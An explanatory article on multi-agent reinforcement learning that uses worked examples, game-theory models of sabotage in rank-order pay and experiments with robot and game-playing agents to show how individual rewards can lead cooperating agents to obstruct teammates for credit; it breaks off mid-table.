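# How individual rewards make cooperating agents block one another for credit

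## Shared tasks, individual rewards and what counts as blocking

In a multi-agent system, several agents (robots, programs or people) act in the same environment. When they share a task, each agent can be rewarded for the group's result or for its own part in it. Rewarding agents for their own parts can give one agent a reason to obstruct another, even though the group then produces less.

Suppose two robots, A and B, carry parcels from a storeroom shelf to a loading bay through a doorway wide enough for only one robot. Each robot earns a point for every parcel it carries through. When they take turns at the doorway, A delivers four parcels an hour and B, which is faster, delivers eight. If A instead stops in the doorway on its way back whenever B is waiting on the other side with a parcel, B loses time and A reaches the next parcel on the shelf first. Each robot then delivers five parcels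 an hour, so A earns one more point than before, but the pair delivers ten parcels instead of twelve.

Credit is the part of a joint result that the reward rule assigns to one agent. The parcels on the shelf are contestable credit, because A can win one by keeping it from B. An agent blocks a teammate when it acts, or withholds help, in a way that lowers the teammate's output and raises or protects the agent's own credit or rank. Whether A gains overall from blocking B depends partly on how much time A wastes in the doorway.

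### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes part of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, and its return is the sum of its rewards over a run. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes agents that start with policies that pick actions at random and gradually change them to favour actions that bring higher returns. If stopping in the doorway tends to bring robot A more points, training makes A stop there more often, even if nobody programmed it to obstruct and it has no notion of a rival. The word "blocking" therefore describes what a behaviour does and how the reward sustains it, without implying malice.

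The usual model for several learning agents is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. It has these parts:

- a set of agents, numbered 1 to n;
- a set of states, with probabilities for the starting state;
- a set of actions for each agent, whose simultaneous choices form the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ);
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ follows when the agents take joint action a in state s;
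- one reward function Rᵢ(s, a, s′) for each agent i.

In the doorway example, the state consists of where the robots are, what they carry and what is on the shelf. The actions are moving, picking up, putting down and waiting. The model is called "Markov" because the next state and the rewards depend only on the current state and the joint action. Since each agent's reward depends on the joint action, A's choice to stand still can affect B's reward as well as its own. Every agent sees the whole state in the basic model, but in a common variant each sees only part of it, as a robot with one forward-facing camera would.

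The designer can choose the reward functions. Under a team reward they are identical, R₁ = R₂ = … = Rₙ, and both robots receive a point whenever either carries a parcel through. Under an individual reward, Rᵢ depends on what the rule credits to agent i. Albrecht and colleagues use a foraging game in which robots collect items from a grid, some of which they can collect alone and some only together. Their implementation rewards only the robots that took part in a collection, and they note that this can lead robots to try to reach items before the others do, although the same robots may need each other a moment later. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from football. Players who all want their team to win will pass to whoever has the best chance of scoring. If each player also gets a bonus for each goal they score, teammates can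 no longer fully rely on that pass, though everyone still wants to win.

### Why designers use individual rewards at all

A team reward is given for exactly the result the designer wants, but it contains no information about which agent did what. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent's actions contributed to a joint result. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate it with three of their foraging robots. Each robot has a skill level, and robots next to an item can collect it if their levels add up to at least the item's level. All three try to collect at the same moment. Two succeed together, the third fails because its level is too low, and all three receive +1. Training then reinforces the third robot's failed attempt, and the useless moves that led up to it, along with the successful attempts. Individual rewards reduce this problem but don't remove it. If only the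 two successful robots received +1, each would still have to learn that the third had not contributed.

A team reward becomes a noisier signal of each agent's contribution as the team grows. In a warehouse with a hundred equally busy robots, each robot's own work would account for about 1% of the team reward. Wang, Damani and colleagues (2022) note in *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* that rewards therefore vary widely, especially early in training, when many agents are still exploring. An older experiment in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) gave each of six agents the average of their rewards. On average, the agents did worse than when they competed, because each agent's reward now depended on the others' actions. When the group no longer included an agent that acted at random, the learning agents did slightly better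 than in competition, but only after many iterations.

A team reward can also leave an agent idle. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, called this the "lazy agent" problem. Once one agent has learned something useful, the second agent's exploration gets in its way and lowers the team's reward, so the second agent learns to stay out of the way. They give the example of a two-player football team that learns from goals scored, where the weaker player's shots turn out worse on average and that player learns not to shoot. The problem also appeared in one of their maze tasks, in which two agents fetched items through a single corridor and the team earned 3 points for a pick-up and 5 for a drop-off. A version of their method with a separate network for each agent produced a lazy agent, but a version in which the agents shared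 one network, with an extra input identifying each agent's role, learned the task perfectly. Because both agents receive the same reward, the lazy agent gains nothing at its partner's expense.

Du and colleagues describe individual rewards as easier to learn from. Wang and colleagues agree that local rewards speed up learning, but add that they can induce selfish behaviour that lowers the overall result. In multi-robot path planning, for instance, each robot earns its reward by reaching its own target, while the designer judges the system by throughput, the number of arrivals per time step.

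However, a shared reward is sometimes a clearer signal than an individual one. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) analyses a situation in which visiting one place earns nothing by itself but makes a reward r available at another. An agent on its own receives 0 for the visit, but in a team of n agents that splits its rewards equally, it receives at least r/n if a teammate is at the other place to collect. Similarly, if two robots earn one point per parcel, a robot that holds a door open for its partner gets half a point if they share rewards and nothing if they do not.

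Agents can also be given a mix of shared and individual rewards. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022), a population could earn over 30% more reward when its agents partly pursued personal or subgroup goals than when they pursued only the goals of the whole population. Difference rewards, which reward an agent for its marginal contribution to the group's result, are another attempt to give each agent a clear signal without making it selfish. Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, still treat reward design for several agents as unsolved, and ask how to divide the credit when two robots lift a tabletop together. They argue for replacing hand-written rewards, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty, but two of the four problems they list, credit assignment and the conflict between individual and collective incentives, also appear in the earlier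 reviews.

### Measuring the cost to the group

Whether blocking harms the group depends on how we measure social welfare, that is, how well the whole group does. The default here is the sum of all agents' task rewards. Two common alternatives are the return of the worst-off agent, which Du and colleagues trace to the philosopher John Rawls, and Nash welfare, which is the product of the returns. When all returns are positive, their geometric mean gives the same ranking as their product. The three measures give different results even in the doorway example. Suppose there is a third arrangement, in which A always gives way to B.

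| At the doorway | A's parcels | B's parcels | Sum | Lowest return | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always gives way | 2 | 11 | 13 | 2 | 22 | 4.7 |
| The robots take turns | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 32 | 5.7 |
| A obstructs B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 5.0 |

The sum of returns is highest when A always gives way, Nash welfare is highest when the robots take turns, and the worst-off robot's return is highest when A obstructs B. An experimenter who tracked only the worst-off robot's return would therefore record A's blocking as a success.

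Albrecht and colleagues define welfare as the sum of the agents' returns and fairness as their product. In their example, the pairs of returns (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 3) all add up to 6 but have products of 5, 8 and 9. The product is a poor measure of fairness when some returns aren't positive. If one agent's return is zero, the product is zero whatever the others earn. Negative returns are worse, because (−0.1, −100, 100) has a product of 1,000 and so counts as fairer than (−0.1, 1, 1), whose product is −0.1. These disagreements disappear under a team reward because every agent has the same return.

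The sum has to count only the task itself, in this case parcels moved, and leave out any bonuses or transfers that a designer adds during training. Otherwise, a change to the reward rule could raise "welfare" even if the agents moved no more parcels.

### Behaviour that resembles blocking

A robot that stands in a doorway while its partner waits may be blocking, or it may just be in the way. Interference is loss of output because agents get in each other's way, whether or not any of them gains from it, and it is normal among robots in tight spaces. *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* traces it to robots competing for physical space. A robot working alone suffers no interference, a larger group suffers more, and in a crowded enough arena the robots spend all their time avoiding one another and bring nothing home. *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025) notes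 that adding robots beyond a critical number can lower the output of the whole swarm. In that paper's simulator, robots that come close to one another rotate on the spot to avoid a collision, and they collect no samples while they rotate.

Agents can obstruct one another severely even when they aren't competing for credit. *3D Multi-Robot Patrolling with a Two-Level Coordination Strategy* (2019) describes patrol robots that "continuously obstruct each other" in a corridor, at a crossroad and on a ramp between floors. A better method for resolving route conflicts relieved the congestion without a new reward. Sunehag and colleagues built a task similar to the doorway example but without the motive to block. Two agents start at opposite ends of a map and must swap sides. In one version of the map, they have to use a single corridor, and if they meet inside, one has to back out. The team scores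 whenever either agent arrives, so neither can gain by holding the other up, and any jam comes from poor coordination.

Free-riding also differs from blocking. Du and colleagues describe free-riders as those who benefit from a public good without contributing their share. Suppose the robots also had to restock the shelf, which takes time. If A left all the restocking to B and went on taking parcels, A would be free-riding. Withholding help can also be blocking, so the two differ in how the agent fares when its teammate does better. A free-rider gains when B restocks more, while a blocker gains because B delivers less.

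Finally, incompetence covers agents that have not learned the task or cannot do it. A robot early in training may stop in a doorway because its actions are still close to random. Both the robot and its partner lose points as a result.

### What an observer has to measure

No single measurement separates all four, but the most direct one is who gains from the obstruction. In a simulation, an observer can take a moment when A is standing in the doorway, restart from that state many times with A stepping aside instead, and compare the average returns. Over the hour in the opening example, obstruction raises A's return by 1 and lowers B's by 3, which is the pattern of blocking. If both returns fall, interference or incompetence is the likelier explanation.

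An accidental jam sometimes leaves one robot better placed, so a gain for A does not prove that it was blocking for credit. A stronger test is to retrain the robots from scratch under a team reward, keeping the building, number of robots, learning algorithm and amount of training the same. If A stood in the doorway because that won it credit, it should now do so less often, while accidental congestion should remain because the doorway is no wider. The robots are retrained from scratch because a policy that has already learned to obstruct may keep doing so for some time after the reward for it is removed.

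| | Effect on the agent's own return | With more training under the same reward | After retraining with a team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Rises because the teammate produces less | Persists or becomes more frequent | Fades |
| Interference | Usually falls; any gain is luck | Shrinks only as far as agents learn to avoid each other | Largely remains |
| Free-riding | Rises through saved effort; falls if the teammate produces less | Persists | Depends on whether the agents also share the cost of effort |
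| Incompetence | Falls | Fades, if the agent is able to learn the task | Remains, and may get worse |

Switching to a team reward removes the motive to block, but it also introduces the credit-assignment and lazy-agent problems. A robot may leave the doorway because it has stopped doing much of anything, so the observer has to count delivered parcels as well as obstructions. If the doorway is clear but deliveries have fallen, the new reward has replaced one failure with another. A complementary check keeps the individual reward and gives each robot its own shelf. The doorway is as narrow as before, but A can no longer win a parcel by delaying B. If obstruction continues at the same rate, competition for credit probably never caused it.

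Timing is further evidence of blocking if a robot stops in the doorway mainly when its partner, B, is waiting with a parcel and hardly ever when B is elsewhere. Ordinary congestion can produce some of the same correlation, since a jam requires both robots to be near the door. It is therefore better to compare how often the robot stops when B is nearby with a parcel and when B is equally close without one.

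## Theory: when blocking a teammate pays

The doorway robots worked at different speeds, so the incentives are easier to calculate in another invented example with two equally fast agents, A and B. Each delivers 10 items in a working period if neither blocks the other, and earns one point for every item it delivers itself. An agent that blocks gains g = 1 item, and its victim loses l = 4 items. If both block, each delivers 10 + 1 − 4 = 7 items. The table gives A's points first and B's second.

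| | B does not block | B blocks |
|---|---|---|
| A does not block | 10, 10 | 6, 11 |
| A blocks | 11, 6 | 7, 7 |

If B does not block, A earns 11 by blocking and 10 by holding back. If B does block, A earns 7 by blocking and 6 by holding back. A does better by blocking either way, and so does B, yet when both block they get 7 each instead of 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Their combined total falls from 20 items to 17 when one agent blocks and to 14 when both do.

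### Three conditions

The blocker's gain of one item already subtracts what it could have delivered while blocking. Suppose A takes two items that B would otherwise have delivered, but could have delivered one item itself in the time it spent blocking. A is then one item ahead. B loses four items, the two that A took and two more through delay. The two items A took still count toward the group's total, so the group loses three items, two from B's delay and one from the time A spent blocking.

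Under an individual reward, blocking pays in a single period only if three things hold:

- credit is contestable;
- A is able to obstruct B, for instance because both need the same doorway;
- obstructing costs A less than it wins.

Without the first condition, A has no motive to block, even though the reward is still individual. If the agents had separate shelves, blocking would take A as long as delivering one item and gain it nothing, so A would deliver 9 items instead of 10. If blocking took no time, A would be indifferent between blocking and not blocking.

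Contestability can change within one task. While the shelf is full, B can take an item and still leave plenty for A, but when only a few items are left, each one B takes is one A cannot have. An agent may therefore have reason to block only towards the end of a run.

Blocking increases the number of items the group delivers if g is larger than l, which might happen when a fast agent pushes a slow one aside. The rest of the analysis assumes that l is larger than g.

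### How much reward must agents exchange?

A reward exchange gives each agent a stake in its teammate's output. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and passes on the rest. With two agents, A receives s times its own points plus (1 − s) times B's. Blocking then changes A's reward by

s·g − (1 − s)·l.

Blocking a cooperative teammate lowers A's reward when s is below l/(g + l), which is 4/5, or 0.8, in the example. A therefore has to give up more than a fifth of its own reward before blocking leaves it worse off. At s = 0.9, blocking earns A 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 6 = 10.5 points, more than the 10 it would get without blocking. At s = 0.7, blocking earns it only 0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × 6 = 9.5.

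The threshold depends only on the ratio of the victim's loss to the blocker's gain. The higher this ratio, the less reward the agents need to exchange to remove the incentive to block. If the victim loses 9 items and the blocker gains 1, it is enough for each agent to keep less than 90% of its own reward and give the rest to the other.

Larger teams need more exchange. With n agents, suppose each splits what it passes on equally among its n − 1 teammates. If A blocks one of them, A feels only its own slice of the victim's loss, and its reward changes by s·g − (1 − s)·l/(n − 1). Blocking stops paying when

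s < l/((n − 1)g + l).

| Number of agents | Blocking stops paying when s is below | Share kept under an equal split, 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

An equal split gives every agent the same reward, so it differs from a team reward only in scale. It lies below the threshold for any team size as long as l exceeds g. A designer can use a team reward without knowing l or g, but has to estimate both to let agents keep as much of their own reward as possible. One way to do this is to train agents in a simulated game at several values of s.

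The formula assumes that a blocker harms one teammate. An agent that stands in a doorway everybody uses may make every teammate lose l items. Its own reward then falls by a share of each loss. These shares add up to (1 − s)·l, so the threshold is again 0.8 for a team of any size.

### Absolute and relative reward

So far, each agent's reward has depended on how many items it delivers. A relative reward depends on an agent's rank or its lead over others, so blocking a teammate can increase the blocker's reward even when the blocker delivers fewer items.

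Suppose the agents have separate shelves but still share the doorway, and they tie at 10 items each when neither blocks. If only A blocks, it loses one item and B loses four, so A wins 9 to 6. A would have no reason to block if each item earned one point, but it has a strong reason if the only reward is a prize for first place, because blocking alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 100%. B has the same incentive. If both block, they tie at 5 and each again has an even chance of the prize, but the total falls from 20 items to 10.

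A prize can have this effect even when it is added to the ordinary reward. Suppose each item earns one point and first place earns an extra W points. Blocking raises A's chance of winning the prize from 1/2 to 1 if B doesn't block, and from 0 to 1/2 if B does. In both cases A gains W/2 points on average and gives up one, so A does better by blocking whenever W is more than 2. A prize worth slightly more than two items is therefore enough to halve the output of a pair that could deliver twenty.

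Separate shelves don't protect against blocking here, because A can move up in rank only if B moves down. Rewarding the size of the lead has a similar effect. A's lead grows from 0 to 3 when it blocks, and in general this kind of reward makes blocking worthwhile whenever the blocker loses fewer items than the victim does.

### Rank-order pay and sabotage

The economic theory of such rewards starts from the case for using them. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, modelled two workers who compete for a fixed prize. Worker j produces

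qⱼ = μⱼ + εⱼ,

where μⱼ is the worker's investment in skill and εⱼ is luck. Investment has a cost C(μ), which rises ever more steeply. The worker with the higher output receives W₁ and the other receives W₂, however close the result. When the workers are alike, each invests up to the point where

C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂)·h(0).

The left side is the cost of a little more investment. On the right, h(0) measures how likely a near-tie is, and so how often a little more output would change the winner. Investment therefore depends on the gap between the prizes, while their level affects only whether a worker enters the contest.

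Lazear and Rosen found that, if workers are indifferent to risk and firms compete for them, the best prize gap leads workers to invest exactly as much as they would if each were paid for output. Rank-based pay is then better where it is cheaper to see who did better than to measure by how much. They suggest this is why firms pay sales staff for output but have executives compete for promotion.

However, this model assumes that worker j cannot affect the other worker's output and that workers choose their investments early in life, before they know whom they will face. Because the model rules out sabotage, its efficiency result does not show that rank-based pay is safe for people or robots who work side by side. Lazear and Rosen also note that a worker who must beat a fixed standard has the same incentive to invest as one who must beat a rival. When sabotage is possible, the fixed standard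 has an advantage because there is no rival to hold back.

Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, brought sabotage into the theory. He defined it as any costly action by one worker that adversely affects another's output. When pay depends on comparisons between workers, he concluded, some pay compression, meaning a smaller gap between winners and losers, is efficient because it reduces uncooperative behaviour. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi (2004), in *Treatment of Hawks and Doves*, give a simplified version of his model in which output is

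qᵢ = μᵢ − θ₋ᵢ + εᵢ.

Here μᵢ is the worker's own effort and θ₋ᵢ is the rival's sabotage. Only the difference between the two outputs determines who wins, so destroying one unit of the rival's output helps a worker as much as producing one more unit. A wider prize gap therefore increases both effort and sabotage.

Tachibanaki and Takeuchi's cost function, ½(μ² + αθ²), can be used to work out how sabotage changes the best prize gap. Here μ is effort, θ is sabotage, and α sets how costly sabotage is compared with work. If D is the prize gap multiplied by h(0), each worker chooses effort D and sabotage D/α. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi assume that sabotage is less costly than work (α below 1), which makes output negative, a result they attribute to their simple production function. If α is 3 instead, and a unit of output is worth 1, each worker produces D and loses D/3 to the rival's sabotage. Output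 minus costs is then ⅔(D − D²) per worker, which is highest at D = ½. Without sabotage it would be D − ½D², which is highest at D = 1, so sabotage halves the best prize gap in this example.

The possibility of sabotage thus halves the best prize gap. An employer who kept the larger gap would get more output, ⅔ per worker instead of ⅓, but the cost of effort and sabotage would equal the value of that output. Amegashie (2013) points out in *Sabotage in Contests* that whether a smaller gap also raises output depends on how much productive effort it discourages. In the delivery example, the agents' effort is fixed, so cutting the prize below 2 points raises the total from 10 back to 20.

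Sabotage can also lower output before anyone has been harmed. Chowdhury and Gürtler's *Sabotage in Contests* (2015) describes a discouragement effect, in which contestants who expect sabotage put in less effort and the best may not enter at all. Amegashie's review cites models by Chen and by Münster in which the most able contestant attracts the most sabotage because they are the greatest threat to the others. In Amegashie's own two-stage model, raising the prize beyond a certain point increases sabotage but not productive effort.

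Adding agents weakens the motive to sabotage one particular rival for a prize. If A weakens one rival among many, all the other rivals benefit as well, so A's own gain is smaller. Amegashie credits this result to Konrad, who called it the dispersion effect. Under a reward exchange, adding agents has the opposite effect because it weakens the deterrent. The dispersion effect doesn't apply to an agent that can hold up everyone at once by standing in the only doorway.

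Keeping rivals apart limits their ability to obstruct one another, which is the second condition. According to Amegashie, Lazear noted that AT&T used to choose its president from its subsidiaries rather than its head office, apparently because candidates who worked in the same building sabotaged one another more. Laboratory experiments have also found more sabotage when the gap between prizes is wider.

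### Why sharing weakens effort

Sharing rewards equally may remove the motive to block, but it gives team members a reason to free-ride when only total output is observable. Holmstrom (1982) made this classic argument in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, and Border (2004) sets out the proof in *Moral hazard in teams*.

The group does best when each agent works until the cost of a little more effort equals the value of the extra output. A self-interested agent stops earlier, when the cost equals its own share of that value. To work as much as is best for the group, each agent would have to receive the whole value of the extra output. A team of n agents would then have to pay out that value n times, which is impossible if it can only divide what it has produced. Border's full proof covers both smooth pay rules and rules with sudden jumps.

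In a reward exchange, the designer creates the same problem deliberately, by diluting each agent's reward despite being able to see who delivered what. To calculate the loss in a simple case, let an agent's effort e produce output worth e at a cost to the agent of ½e². The best effort for the group is 1. An agent that keeps a share s of its own output chooses e = s, because what it receives from teammates does not depend on its own effort. Output minus cost is then a fraction 2s − s² of its maximum.

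For two agents, setting s just below 0.8 removes the motive to block and preserves 96% of that value, while an equal split preserves 75%. For five agents, s just below 0.5 preserves 75% and an equal split only 36%. On these assumptions, an equal split loses far more value than exchanging just enough to stop the blocking. The calculation applies only to agents whose reward includes a penalty for effort. A simulated robot with no penalty for energy or time has no reason to shirk, though it may still learn poorly from a diluted signal.

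Holmstrom's solution was to stop paying out everything the team produces. In Border's version, each agent receives a fixed sum, large enough to outweigh its effort, if the team reaches the best possible output, and nothing otherwise. For the two delivery agents, the rule might give each of them 9 points if they deliver 20 items between them and none if they fall short. Blocking would lower the total to 17, and the blocker would lose its whole reward. But an accidental jam would have the same result. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that such contracts do not generally achieve the best effort when agents dislike risk.

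Free-riding aside, a shared result deters sabotage only if every member wants the team to succeed. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, modelled two groups competing for a prize that benefits some members and harms others, as when regions compete to host an airport. In equilibrium, members who would benefit never sabotage their own group, but those who would be harmed may. A team reward avoids this conflict by giving every agent the same stake, provided no agent has another reward that works against it.

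A middle course is to divide the total according to agents' contributions, but less than proportionally. *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2008) cites a model by Beviá and Corchón in which agents spend less time on sabotage when their shares are less sensitive to individual contributions. The original delivery example, in which A earns 10 points without blocking, shows why. If A and B divide the total in proportion to their deliveries, each gets the points for its own items, and blocking raises A's score to 11. If they divide it in proportion to the square roots of their deliveries, blocking leaves A with about 57.5% of 17 points, or 9.8, so A is better off not blocking. If they use the squares instead, A gains even from the more wasteful blocking that leaves the score at 9 to 6, because it then gets 69% of 15 points, or 10.4.

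In Holmstrom's model, competition is useful only because comparing agents gives information about their effort. For instance, when bad luck lowers everyone's output, a comparison helps separate luck from effort. If an agent's rank adds no information about effort beyond the agent's own output, rewarding rank creates a motive for sabotage without any benefit.

### Equal pay as a defence

Sabotage can occur even when agents are paid only if the whole team succeeds. Bose and colleagues model an employer who pays two agents only if their joint project succeeds. Each agent adds to the probability of success, at a cost that depends on a personal cost factor k. Agents can also raise or lower each other's k within fixed limits, at no cost to themselves. A scientist might do this by sharing findings with a colleague or withholding them.

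The outcome depends on when the employer sets the payments. If the employer commits to them first, each agent helps the other as much as possible, because a more productive colleague makes success more likely. If the agents act first, each sabotages the other as much as possible. When an agent's colleague becomes less productive, the employer can achieve success more cheaply through the agent than through the colleague, so it offers the agent a larger payment to work harder.

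The numerical results have the same structure as the delivery example. When the project is worth 4 and each agent can set the other's cost factor anywhere from 8 to 10, the agents' expected profits are as follows, with A's first.

| | B helps A fully | B sabotages A fully |
|---|---|---|
| A helps B fully | 0.347, 0.347 | 0.319, 0.351 |
| A sabotages B fully | 0.351, 0.319 | 0.322, 0.322 |

This too is a prisoner's dilemma. Although the reward depends on the team's result, agents can still compete for credit because the employer has not yet decided how much to pay each of them. A designer could create the same incentive by changing the weights on agents' rewards midway through training to favour agents that look more productive.

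The employer can remove the incentive to sabotage by committing to equal pay. It can still choose the amount later but must pay both agents the same. If A sabotages B, A's profit falls from 0.347 to 0.333, because the project is less likely to succeed and A's payment does not rise relative to B's. Both agents help fully, and the employer's profit rises from 2.210 to 2.381, a gain of almost 8%. When sabotage can double the agents' cost factors, from 8 to 16, the gain is about 26%.

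Equal pay can leave a markedly more productive agent worse off. In one case, such an agent's profit falls from 0.348 to 0.334 because its payment drops to match its colleague's. Equal pay is also unnecessary when the agents' contributions strengthen each other enough, since each then loses too much by weakening the other.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that sabotage has no downside for the saboteur. In the table, an agent gains only about 1% by sabotaging a helpful colleague, so even a small effort or a slight risk of punishment would cancel the gain. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that agents may sabotage less when it has a downside, and suggest that a small difference in pay might then be better than none. The figures come from worked examples, which show that the mechanism is possible but not how common it is.

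### Repeated play, retaliation and imperfect learning

Agents that meet repeatedly can punish each other for blocking. Suppose each period of the original delivery example is followed by another with probability δ, and each agent holds back until the other blocks, then blocks in every later period. An agent that blocks first gains one item now but loses three in each later period, because it gets 7 instead of 10. Holding back is the better choice when δ is at least g/l, or 0.25, so even agents that expect to meet only a few times could sustain cooperation.

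The threat to retaliate is credible because an agent whose teammate is going to block anyway earns 7 by blocking and 6 by holding back. However, the agents need to know who blocked and to remember it, and they must not know which period is the last. If they do know, both block in the last period because no punishment can follow. Since both will block then whatever happens earlier, they have no reason to hold back in the second-to-last period either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first.

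An accidental block can also start a cycle of retaliation. Suppose each agent copies what the other did in the previous period, and A blocks the doorway by mistake. B blocks in the next period, A in the one after that, and they keep alternating. The pair delivers 17 items per period instead of 20 until one of them does not retaliate. More forgiving agents recover sooner but are easier to exploit.

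The threat of retaliation does not deter blocking when the only reward is a prize for first place. Each agent wins half the time whether both block or neither does, so future mutual blocking would leave neither worse off. Retaliation can deter blocking only if the agents also earn something for the items themselves.

These calculations assume that agents know the payoffs and respond to them correctly, but learning agents have to discover the payoffs. If an agent's return varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 items, it needs about 72 runs with blocking and 72 without before a gain of one item is twice the standard error of the difference. A calculated gain may therefore have no effect on an agent that trains for less time or seldom tries blocking. Accidental jams that happen to coincide with high returns can also teach an agent to block when blocking does not raise its average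 return.

The same noise makes the exchange thresholds less sharp. At s = 0.7, which is below the threshold of 0.8, blocking lowers the agent's reward by only half a point, and with equally noisy rewards it would take about 288 runs of each kind to detect the difference. At an equal split, blocking lowers the reward by 1.5 points, and 32 runs of each kind are enough. A designer who wants learning agents to reliably stop blocking may therefore have to set s well below the theoretical threshold and accept some loss of effort.

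Learning agents may also be unable to retaliate as the repeated game requires. In a Markov game, a policy that depends only on the current state cannot respond to who stood in the doorway earlier, unless the designer includes that history in the state or gives the agent a memory. Without this information, agents can face the same incentives as in a single meeting, even if they meet thousands of times.

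## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers can test whether learning agents discover blocking for themselves by training them on the same task under different reward rules and comparing what they do. They have run such comparisons since the 1990s, and the results conflict. The team reward produced better teams in some tasks, and the individual reward did in others.

### Early experiments with robot teams

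In *Learning Roles* (1997), Balch trained teams of four simulated soccer robots against a fixed, hand-coded team. Each robot could move to the ball, get behind it, or drop to the back of the field, and it learned which to do depending on whether it was already behind the ball. Under the team reward, all four robots received +1 when their side scored and −1 when the other side did. Under the individual reward, only the robot nearest the ball at that moment received the +1 or −1. Each experiment had ten trials of 100 games. Robots with the team reward won by an average of 6 points to 4, even counting games from early in training, while those with the individual reward lost by 4 to 6.

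The individual reward was easier to learn from, although robots trained with it played worse. After 100 games, they were changing their policies about 0.05 times per game, compared with 0.25 times for robots with the team reward. All four robots with the individual reward ended up with the same policy, and Balch illustrates how a team of identical robots can bunch together on its way to the ball.

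The robots could have bunched together because they were competing for credit, since only the robot nearest the ball earns a reward. But Balch also points out that a defender has little to gain under this rule, because it would often be punished when the other team scored and would never be rewarded. An undefended goal explains the defeats at least as well as obstruction does. None of the three skills was directed at a teammate, so a robot could obstruct another only by going for the same ball. Balch recorded scores, policy changes and the variety of policies on a team, but not how often robots obstructed each other.

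A foraging task gave the opposite result. In *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, Balch trained teams of one to eight simulated robots to collect red and blue objects and carry them to the bin of the matching colour. He compared an individual reward for each delivery, a team reward that all robots received whenever any of them delivered, and a "shaped" individual reward that also rewarded intermediate steps such as picking up an object. Teams trained with the two individual rewards did about equally well, and neither kind differed significantly from the best hand-coded team. Teams trained with the team reward did worst.

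Balch did not measure obstruction here either, and his robots could not easily have learned to block their teammates, because every skill included a routine for avoiding other robots. That routine was also why he left a penalty for prolonged interference out of the shaped reward.

In both tasks the team reward led to more varied teams, which helped in soccer but coincided with worse results in foraging. A soccer team needs someone to stay back, whereas a foraging team's output is the sum of what its members deliver. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) examine more generally when varied teams do better. They build the team's reward from one rule that turns the agents' efforts on each task into a score and another that combines the scores, and ask which objectives suit a team of specialists.

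### Changing the price of a partner's failure

In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained two agents to play Pong, a video game in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Each agent had its own neural network and learned from the screen images. An agent that missed the ball always lost one point. The agent that had put the ball past it received ρ points, and the experimenters varied ρ across nine values from +1 to −1.

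At ρ = 1, one agent's gain equals the other's loss. At ρ = −1, both agents lose a point when either one misses, so the reward is a team reward. The table gives averages over ten test games for six of the nine values of ρ.

| ρ | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before the serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
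| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.5 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.7 | 0.01 | 393 |

Rallies became roughly a hundred times longer, but only when ρ was near the bottom of its range. At ρ = −0.5, each agent already received half the other's penalty when the other missed, yet rallies were no longer than between fully competitive agents. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that cooperation might have appeared at higher values of ρ if the networks had not overestimated future rewards. The serving rule may also have contributed. The agent that has just scored serves next, so it can postpone the next risk by waiting, and agents with ρ at or below zero learned not to serve. Random actions alone produce a delay of about 400 frames. Either way, the result fits the earlier point that learning agents may need a stronger incentive than the calculated threshold.

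In the longest rallies, both agents moved to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball horizontally back and forth, sometimes without end. They did not always settle into this pattern, so the average of 655 hits has a standard deviation of 543.

The number of hits per point roughly measures whether agents are trying to beat each other, although it also depends on how well they play. Angled shots that bounce off the walls became less common before rallies became longer, so the agents' play had begun to change by ρ = −0.5. The experiment provides little evidence of how much blocking harms a team, because at ρ = 1 the two agents' rewards always add up to zero and they therefore have no joint result to damage.

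Two-on-two matches are closer to the problem because each agent has a teammate, and only one player can hold the ball at a time. In *On Multi-Agent Learning in Team Sports Games*, Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues (2019) used a simplified simulator of a team-sports video game. In one-on-one matches, an agent rewarded only for the score had learned little and made 22% of the goals, compared with 80% when it also received 0.8 points for gaining the ball and lost 0.8 for losing it.

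They then gave one learning agent a scripted teammate and two scripted opponents, and varied whose possession of the ball counted toward the agent's reward. With a team reward, which counted gains and losses of the ball by either teammate, the agent learned nothing useful and its team lost. With an individual reward for its own possession, it chased opponents, took the ball and shot. When the agent kept this individual reward but also lost 0.8 points each time its teammate lost the ball to the opponents, it defended more and passed to its teammate.

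| Reward for possession | Goals: learner | Goals: teammate | Goals: opponents | Possession: learner | Possession: teammate | Possession: opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 54% | 20% | 26% | 30% | 18% | 52% |
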